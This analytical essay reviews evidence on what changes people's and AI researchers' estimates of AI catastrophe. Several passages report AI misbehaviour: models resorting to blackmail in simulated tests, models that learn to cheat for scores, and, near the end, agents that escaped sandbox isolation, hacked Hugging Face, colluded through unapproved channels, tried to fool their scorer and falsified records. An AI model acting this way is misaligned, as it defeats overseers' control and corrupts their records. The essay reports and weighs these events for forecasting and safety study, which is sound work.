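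This makes the compellingness ratings nearly useless as a measure of persuasion. Nobody asked people what the argument was compelling evidence for, so they may have been rating whether AI will help to make music, which is easy to believe. The ratings were also often inconsistent with the estimates. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

Arguments about ordinary human activity going wrong raised estimates most. They covered people using AI for bad ends, tools capable of catastrophe, and events moving too fast to control. Arguments about AI as a dangerous new agent, such as a second intelligent species, came next. Three arguments ranked near the bottom: that AI systems are black boxes, that AI will have large impacts, and that many interacting AIs could produce a bad outcome. The two people who wrote the arguments had also thought these three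 were the weakest, which is some reason to believe the ranking. But each argument had only about 45 readers in the main poll. On average, about nine of them raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so one or two people could have changed an argument's rank.

### Why expert opinion did worst

The argument that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction did worst, although campaigners use expert opinion constantly. A commenter pointed out that many readers had already given a higher number, so the experts' figure would have lowered their estimates. This seems right, since the average respondent already put the risk above 5%, and it means that the readers who lowered their estimates were responding sensibly.

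Expert warnings can also fail because the audience distrusts the experts. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

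For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures. The August groups also had different participants, and the script had changed in other ways, such as a new admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The comparison is therefore suggestive, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the incident.

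Campaigners usually care more about whether people will act than about how likely people think doom is. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages, four at a time, and pick those most and least likely to make them do something like sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers want to mobilize the public and take this as a reason to talk about other harms. The result doesn't show that the existential messages were unconvincing, because someone can believe a danger is real and still be more willing to sign a petition about their children.

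A poll from the summer of 2026 suggests how common that combination is. Of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Perhaps those who expect extinction but don't prioritize AI think nothing can be done, or that extinction is a long way off. Many of them may also not believe it the way they believe their rent will go up. If so, an argument that raises the number they give a pollster may not change much else.

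### An hour at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes to about 180 people at Harvard, presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections collected from academics and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

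*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

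The mean measures the change better than the median does. The median moved by 20 points even though 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer twice, because a few people crossing a boundary between answer ranges near the middle can shift it by a whole range. Of the others, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one. The rise in the mean is equivalent to about 0.4 bits, four times as much as in the AI Impacts poll.

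People who had heard less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

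Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections Kestin raised. A simpler explanation is that they had already heard the arguments. Only two of the ten experts (20%) went down, which is no evidence of a trend. It is a little more informative that none went up. The chance of this would be about 2% if the experts had been as likely to go up as the audience as a whole, and about 8% if they had been as likely to as the group just below them.

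The familiarity ratings may be biased because people gave them only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might well decide that they had known only a little before. That would put the people who moved most into the low-familiarity groups and could produce part of the pattern. People also labelled themselves "expert", and the label referred to knowledge of these arguments, not to work in AI or skill at forecasting.

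Matching the two surveys person by person avoids the 2022 tournament's problem with dropouts, but the audience still wasn't typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and only half of them completed both surveys. Their starting median was about ten times the AI researchers' 5%, although the assumption of unimpeded development may explain some of the difference.

There was also no control group, so nobody knows how answers would have changed after an hour of something else. Some people may have felt that they ought to look persuaded. One of the two researchers was the speaker, and they didn't survey anyone again later. Kestin and Soares compared two hypotheses, that upward moves were more likely than downward ones and that both were equally likely, and report that the data are 3,734 times more likely under the first. This is strong evidence that answers rose, but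 it doesn't show what caused the rise or whether AI is dangerous. The researchers also note that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which they see as a sign of real belief updating, but a charismatic speaker with a bad argument would have the same effect.

Comparing people's answers before and after reading is at least better than asking them whether they changed their minds. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of readers said a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. In AI Impacts' before-and-after comparison, only 20% of respondents raised their estimates. The texts and questions differed, but people asked whether an alarming article they just read alarmed them can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

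### What happens when there is a control group

For the largest randomized test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked them about AI's dangers.

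Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another on a scale from 1 to 5, or 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the headlines caused the difference on the five-point scale, but it is less clear what the difference means. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone can think AI capable of causing a catastrophe and still think it very unlikely to, and Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that their question had conflated such judgments. Headlines also contain little argument. They can remind people of a danger, or suggest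 that serious newspapers worry about it, without giving a reason to expect it.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts in an experiment that ran from January to May 2026. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they mainly examined whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found little or no immediate difference. But they also gave 97 people, none with a background in computer science, a "doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages with parts of an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Afterward, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

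Agreement that people might lose control of AI fell slightly after participants read the doomsday packet, but the surveys before and after used different statements. Hou and colleagues changed the statements to avoid repetition, and the later ones were harder to accept. For example, participants judged whether AI can influence opinions before reading, and whether people might become unable to turn it off afterward. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, since they all answered the same questions.

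| Packet | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Doomsday | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| Language models, two neutral versions | 3.17 and 3.23 | 2.88 and 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, two neutral versions | 3.19 and 3.18 | 2.44 and 2.49 |

The doomsday readers ended up about 0.2 points above people who had read neutral explanations of language models. Those people ended up almost 0.4 points above people who had read about systems that recommend films and products. Learning how chatbots work, including that nobody fully understands them, seems to have made loss of control more believable even without a warning about doom. Hou and colleagues didn't test these differences, and the doomsday group was small, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

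### Arguing with a chatbot

Unlike a headline or a printed argument, a chatbot can respond to a particular person's doubts. Controlled trials have tested this on related subjects. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed one of twelve policy topics with a language model, while a control group chatted with one about travel. None of the topics was AI catastrophe, but half were about how people interact with AI chatbots. The control group was important for those topics because simply using a chatbot might change someone's opinion of chatbots.

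More worryingly, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. So if a chatbot that argued for AI doom moved thousands of people, that alone would be little evidence that its argument was good. To separate good arguments from merely persuasive ones, a test also has to include arguments for false conclusions.

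### From lecture audiences to forecasters

These changes would be much smaller in percentage points if applied to a superforecaster's starting estimate. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. If that forecaster updated by as many bits as the average person at Harvard, the estimate would rise to about 0.49%. The average update among AI Impacts respondents would raise it to 0.41%. Neither would close much of the gap with people who work on AI risk.

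Forecasters might not update even that much. Those in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration had spent weeks or months on the subject, so they are more like the Harvard attendees who had already heard a great deal about it than like the newcomers. AI experts may also be hard to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), their concern rose only slightly after they read material on AI safety, and the rise may have been due to chance.

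The poll with counterarguments may be the best guide to how forecasters would react, because practiced forecasters look for objections even when none are presented. An argument that persuades people only when nobody mentions an objection will probably do badly with them. But the poll didn't include replies to the counterarguments, which forecasters would hear in a debate.

The ranking of arguments is a poorer guide to what would move superforecasters. The public's average starting estimate was above the experts' 5%, so the figure lowered people's estimates. A typical superforecaster starts far below 5% and would have to move up if they gave the experts' opinion some weight. The argument that did worst with the public could therefore raise a superforecaster's estimate, though the superforecasters in the tournament had seen several estimates of 5% and still finished below 1%.

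## What has changed the minds of AI researchers?

Most AI researchers who describe a large change of mind about the danger say that a new AI system prompted it. Yoshua Bengio had read the main argument four years before he changed his mind, but carried on as usual at the time. Many of his colleagues have never studied the arguments closely, and they might worry more if they did.

### Do researchers who know the arguments worry more?

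*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field, who emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. Few were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature.

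| Idea | Know it well or fairly well | Have heard of it at most |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (getting AI to pursue what people want) | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means.

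The most popular objections were that people overstate catastrophic risks (43% agreed) and that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about (42%). Fewer thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (37%) or that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves (35%). Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, so we can't infer much about anyone's p(doom) from the 77%.

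Respondents who knew the safety ideas worried more. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others, though that 15% is only three or four people. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the research than people who think AGI is a century off. The safety researchers may also have produced much of the correlation. Their average answers are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, and they strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. If they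 also scored two points higher than everyone else on a five-point familiarity scale, that would produce a correlation of roughly −0.16, even if familiarity and worry were unrelated among the other respondents.

The survey included a small experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Field randomly assigned people a short passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing, but no passage clearly changed their views. One complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." With only 87 people split among four readings, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study. But the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration remained skeptical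 after studying the subject for weeks, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain skepticism.

### An hour of conversation in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Nearly all had submitted papers to leading conferences. Gates put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

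Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Some who objected expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch it in testing. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Gates reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that 42 of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new at work. These figures are impressive compared with the tiny effects of short readings, but Gates didn't ask which beliefs had changed, in which direction or by how much. Someone who had only learned that alignment is a research field could truthfully have answered yes. The study had no control group, and few of the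 people Gates first approached agreed to talk, so those who did were probably more open to the subject than most.

Gates also asked 58 people during the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. That share is too high an estimate for the whole group, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. Still, people who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later.

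Hardly anything else predicted who would change their minds. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety and those at higher-ranked universities were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments, but neither sympathy nor expectations about AGI predicted a lasting effect. People who thought AGI would never happen rarely said during the interview that they had changed their minds. Gates concluded that expecting AGI to happen at all is almost a precondition for worrying about it.

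### Which readings researchers liked

Gates and Collin Burns also paid about 28 randomly chosen conference authors to rate introductory readings and talks on AI safety. Each person scored every item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Participants most liked three posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which argue that AI systems can change in kind as they grow. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman ranked next, followed by pieces by Russell and by John Schulman of OpenAI. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard ranked lower, and a talk by Joseph Carlsmith, presenting the argument that superforecasters assessed premise by premise, ranked last. The favorites were mostly technical pieces that machine-learning researchers had written for each other.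 In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

Nobody measured whether the readings changed anyone's estimate of the risk, and a text can be popular because it avoids the disputed claim. Steinhardt's posts hardly mention existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue for it directly. Gates's talk is a partial counterexample because it was about these risks throughout and still did well, but participants probably knew that Gates was running the study. The test is useful for learning how to get researchers to read something, but it is much weaker evidence about what would persuade them.

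### Bengio knew the argument before he believed it

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, has given the most detailed account of a change of mind. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he reviewed a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019. He understood its argument that a superhuman AI might pursue something other than what people intended. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, expected great benefits long before then, and still believed that AI research was on a good path.

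When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was increasingly impressed by its command of language and its apparent reasoning. GPT-4 then improved on that reasoning, probably without a fundamental change in design. He had been working on a method that he thought might supply what was still missing, and he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

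So the event changed one premise, his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, and an argument he had set aside became urgent. Suppose someone thinks AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if it reaches human level within 20 years, but only 2% if there is longer to prepare. If they give the early date a 5% chance, their total risk is 2.9%. If ChatGPT raises that chance to 90%, the total rises to 18%, although they have heard no new argument about what AI would do. The same news would change a typical superforecaster's estimate less, since those in the 2022 tournament still saw little danger when they assumed advanced AI would come early.

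Bengio also credits an argument he heard from Hinton in May 2023. Hinton argued that once a machine uses the principles behind human intelligence, it should soon surpass people, because computers calculate exactly and can share knowledge vastly faster than people can by talking. Bengio had already signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so Hinton's argument can't have started his concern, though it may have deepened it.

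Bengio's change of mind took all winter and much of the spring, according to TIME. He wrote *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) partly because he wanted someone to convince him that there was no need to worry. Evidently nobody did, since in April 2025 he gave a TED talk on those risks and what he considers a safer path, printed in *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025).

### Hinton, copies and a joke

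Hinton's change sounds more abrupt. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying, after he left Google, that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He credits an argument about hardware. As he explains in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, many copies of one model can run on different computers, and all of them can know whatever one copy learns, whereas people have to teach each other slowly.

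That argument gives a reason to expect powerful AI but not dangerous AI, so Hinton adds a version of instrumental convergence, which safety researchers had been discussing for well over a decade. He expects that an AI able to set its own subgoals would seek more control, and thinks it could get that control by manipulating people.

Hinton has described two things that changed his mind. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he recalls his shock when PaLM, a Google language model, explained a joke. On a panel in October 2023, published by the MIT research center CBMM (2023), he instead described an "epiphany" that spring, while working on energy-efficient analog computers, that digital systems might be better than brains. He had thought for 50 years that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain.

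The two accounts are compatible. Programmers could always copy a neural network, but that mattered little while the networks were weak. A model that could explain a joke gave Hinton a reason to think the copies would be useful.

Playtech's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că relația omenirii cu AI-ul superinteligent va semăna* reports that he also came to expect AGI sooner. He used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, but by August 2025 he thought it was 5 to 20. He had also begun proposing that AI be given something like a mother's instinct to care for people, though he didn't know how to do it. In November 2026 he was still worried, and wanted developers to prove to an independent body that a model was safe before releasing it. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) reports that he found it alarming that Paul Christiano expected the danger much sooner than he did.

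Christiano has worked on AI risk for more than a decade, so he is not a convert, but he has become more urgent. In Toronto that month, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He pointed to a surge of mathematical results by AI in October, which he thinks could foreshadow similar gains in AI research, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) adds evidence that training teaches models to cheat for high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

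His total estimate may not have risen much. He now puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That is close to his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future. The two estimates cover different outcomes under different conditions, so the clearest change is in how soon he expects trouble.

### A researcher who became less worried

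Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, instead became more skeptical of arguments for AI doom. In 2021 he and his colleagues published theorems showing that, under certain conditions, the best strategy for most goals is to keep many options open. Others cited the theorems as mathematical support for the claim that advanced AI would seek power. By 2024 Turner was arguing that they have little bearing on real AI systems, because they describe perfectly optimal agents, which training doesn't produce. He also argued that rewards shape a model's behavior without necessarily becoming its goal, and he rejected several other standard arguments for doom.

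Turner still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. The reasons he gave for changing his mind were mainly faults in the arguments, including how people had used his own work, whereas Bengio and Hinton stress what new systems could do.

### Can researchers explain their own changes of mind?

People often remember a gradual change as a single moment, and they may credit the reason that sounds best afterward. Bengio wrote his account within months of changing his mind, which reduces this risk, but he says cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking. Press reports can add errors too. A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio says he never told anyone that. In these accounts, neither he nor Hinton gives a p(doom) from both before and after the change, so we can't calculate how many bits of evidence ChatGPT or PaLM gave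 them.

Famous converts are also a badly skewed sample. Journalists seek out pioneers who turn against their own work, and have little reason to interview someone whose views didn't change after trying ChatGPT. LeCun had much the same expertise as Bengio and Hinton, saw the same systems and stayed unworried. In the large surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was no higher after ChatGPT and GPT-4 than before.

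Bengio had strong reasons to reach the opposite conclusion, which is one point in favor of his account. He describes how painful it was to think that his life's work might be destructive, and how tempting it was to look for reassurance. Self-interest is therefore a poor explanation for his change of mind, although public attention may have made it harder to reverse.

Researchers also influence each other, so their opinions are less independent than they look. Bengio credits Hinton with influencing him, and Christiano's warning alarmed Hinton. Influence can also lower an estimate of the risk, as when Hinton takes other people's opinions into account.

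## What evidence would move the skeptics, and has it arrived?

Bengio and Hinton explained their changes of mind afterward, whereas the 22 participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had to say in advance what would change theirs. Between debates they looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. A few of those questions have now been answered, or nearly so.

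### Searching for cruxes

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions. Every two weeks the staff picked about 11 of the most promising, turned them into precise questions and gave participants roughly ten minutes to forecast each one. Four questions got about an hour each. Participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their probability of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

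A useful measure of a crux has to combine how much an answer would matter with how likely that answer is, so a frightening event can be a poor crux. The skeptics said that two AI disasters within a few years, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage, would raise their median estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030, so they would very probably wait seven years and learn almost nothing.

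### Two measures of a good question

The value of information is how far a person can expect an answer to move them. Write U for the catastrophe and C for a "yes" to the crux question. The distance between two probabilities p and q is

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the value of information is the average distance a person will move:

P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

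The value of discrimination is how much an answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. The gap, G, is the distance between their forecasts, p and q, measured in both directions, D(p, q) + D(q, p). The value of discrimination equals G before the answer minus the average G after it. If it is negative, the answer is expected to widen the gap.

Take the question that did best at narrowing gaps. It was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do three things: make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. Two participants, under the aliases Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (concerned), gave these estimates of the risk of catastrophe:

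| | Blake | Yael | Gap (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 0.493 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 0.696 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 0.401 |

Yael thought a yes was 31.5% likely. With base-10 logarithms, a yes would move Yael a distance of 0.0066 and a no 0.0016, so the value of information is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.234 to Yael, so this question is worth about 1.4% as much. For Blake, who would barely move either way, the question is worth about 0.01% of what certainty would be.

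Rosenberg and colleagues combined Blake's 15% chance of a yes with Yael's 31.5% by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22% for the pair. The average gap after the answer is then 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is a little over 5% smaller than before. In percentage points, the two started almost 23 points apart and would expect to end up about one point closer.

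This question offered the best hope of narrowing the disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up did so for only seven.

### Why nobody expected to move far

The possible changes to Yael's estimate cancel out on average. A yes has a 31.5% chance and would add 7.6 points, and a no has a 68.5% chance and would subtract 3.5 points. Multiplying each change by its chance gives 2.4 points in both cases. This holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. A person who expects evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now, as one skeptic did during the project. For a skeptic at 0.1%, a 1% chance of rising to 1% must be balanced by a 99% chance of falling to about 0.09%.

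Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a question able to close much of the gap probably doesn't exist, since people would already disagree less if it did. But the cancellation rule doesn't prove this, because it limits how far each person expects their own forecast to move, not how far they expect the other person's to move. In their made-up example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and puts doom at 60%, while Bob gives AGI a 1% chance and puts doom at 1%. Both think doom is 60% likely if AGI arrives, so they would agree completely if it did, and their gap would grow somewhat if it didn't. If AGI has a 50% chance, halfway between their forecasts, finding out whether it arrives would close about 40% of their gap on average. The participants found no such question. Even if an evaluator found the dangerous abilities, the groups' median estimates of the risk would still be far apart.

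The 5% figure also averages two very different outcomes. The more likely one is that no evaluator reports such abilities by 2030. Years of progress without them would slightly reassure the concerned group, which accounts for most of the expected narrowing. If an evaluator does report them, the median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%. That is 3.3 bits of evidence, or about 40% of the 8.4 bits that separated the groups at the start. Not every skeptic would respond this way, since Blake would hardly move, but a crux that is weak on average can still provide strong evidence if the less likely outcome occurs.

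The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 25%, compared with 1% for the skeptics. If the concerned group was right about this, the median skeptic's estimate of the chance of AI doom should on average triple by 2030.

### What each side was waiting for

The table lists some of the most informative questions for each group, and the evaluator question for both. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers within a row aren't exactly consistent.

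| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of a yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Skeptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| An AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | Skeptics | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% |
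| Developers try to disable an AI that cost over $10 million after it seeks power | Skeptics | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluator finds the three dangerous abilities | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Evaluator finds the three dangerous abilities | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for a year or more | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
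| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 24% |

The skeptics wanted to see AI do something harmful in the real world, or to see weapons that could plausibly kill everyone. This fits their main objections, that AIs won't seek power by default and that extinction is hard to bring about. Progress in alignment research would reassure the concerned group most. If their alignment question resolved yes, their estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, but the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change.

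Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign that good evidence had appeared. That is sensible, even if it sounds circular for superforecasters to become worried because superforecasters have become worried. But neither group trusted the other's judgment much. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the median skeptic wouldn't react at all, and learning whether they had would be expected to widen the gap between the groups by about 10%.

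The median participant in both groups would learn nothing from several popular topics: faster US economic growth, a law requiring tests before release, and four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence. One skeptic had already reviewed a paper claiming to show instrumental convergence and expected more such papers, and a concerned participant thought it was easy to demonstrate. Another laboratory demonstration would probably do little to persuade skeptics.

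These answers are only people's predictions of how they would react. After the concerned group had considered the two escalating disasters for ten minutes, their median estimate if both happened was 37%. After an hour, it was 17%, below their starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would have little effect on their estimates, yet some lowered them during the project because governments had begun to pay attention.

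### The questions in December 2026

One question is nearly resolved. In 2023 the participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, and in November 2026 mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. The skeptics had given this a 20% chance, and the concerned group 10%. The skeptics had also said that it would hardly affect their estimate of the risk, so a skeptic who is unmoved by the proof is being consistent. Christiano, however, treats the recent surge in AI mathematics as a warning about what comes next.

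Two other questions will probably be answered no. Christiano and Nate Soares are among the five alignment researchers whose change of mind would have reassured the concerned group, and in 2026 both were still giving public warnings. If neither changes his mind by 2030, the other three (Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would all have to halve their estimates for the answer to be yes. The superforecasters hadn't changed their minds by late spring 2026 either. Insider.gr reports that their median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.4%, so a consistent estimate for extinction could be no higher.

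The skeptics also said that a collapse in AI investment or an enforced international pause of at least six months would make them less worried, but neither has happened.

### The Hugging Face breach

The event closest to what the skeptics asked for came in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they got around the controls that kept them off the internet and passed messages to each other through unapproved channels. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An internal research model was mainly responsible.

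OpenAI let METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. One of them describes the findings in Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were meant to be separate found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They were mostly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored their test. Some tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

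Several of the 2023 questions bear on this, and the one about disabling an AI that seeks power comes closest to a yes. Its list of power-seeking behavior includes hacking on the AI's own initiative. OpenAI says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions, and it quarantined the main model's weights, the file of numbers that a model consists of. The model almost certainly cost more than $10 million. Whether a quarantine counts as disabling is debatable, and a skeptic could add that OpenAI had told the models to hack, if not to hack Hugging Face. Even if it does count, the event would be very surprising to the skeptics without being strong evidence of doom. They thought it only 5% likely, but said it would leave their median estimate at 0.20% instead of 0.12%.

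It would matter much more if an evaluator found that AI had the three dangerous abilities, and the breach provides only part of that evidence. The agents gained resources in the form of access to computers and credentials. They also set up a new message board after OpenAI unknowingly wiped the old one. But they didn't avoid deactivation, because OpenAI stopped the test runs once it noticed. Redwood Research says the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, so the investigation didn't test whether they could copy themselves and survive. Cotra wrote in August that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which implies that she didn't think they could yet.

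OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The 2023 project had a question with the same name, but it required more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days, and the breach fell far short of both thresholds.

In 2023, one skeptic gave three reasons why even a yes to the evaluator question needn't mean disaster: the models might barely have the abilities, they might never harm anyone, and people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. OpenAI did respond that way, with tighter isolation and more monitoring. Some concerned participants had similarly said they would be somewhat reassured if evaluators were good enough to catch such abilities by 2030. The breach gives that argument only limited support. An OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant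 those messages were. The company didn't connect the agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had reported it publicly.

### What evaluators have found

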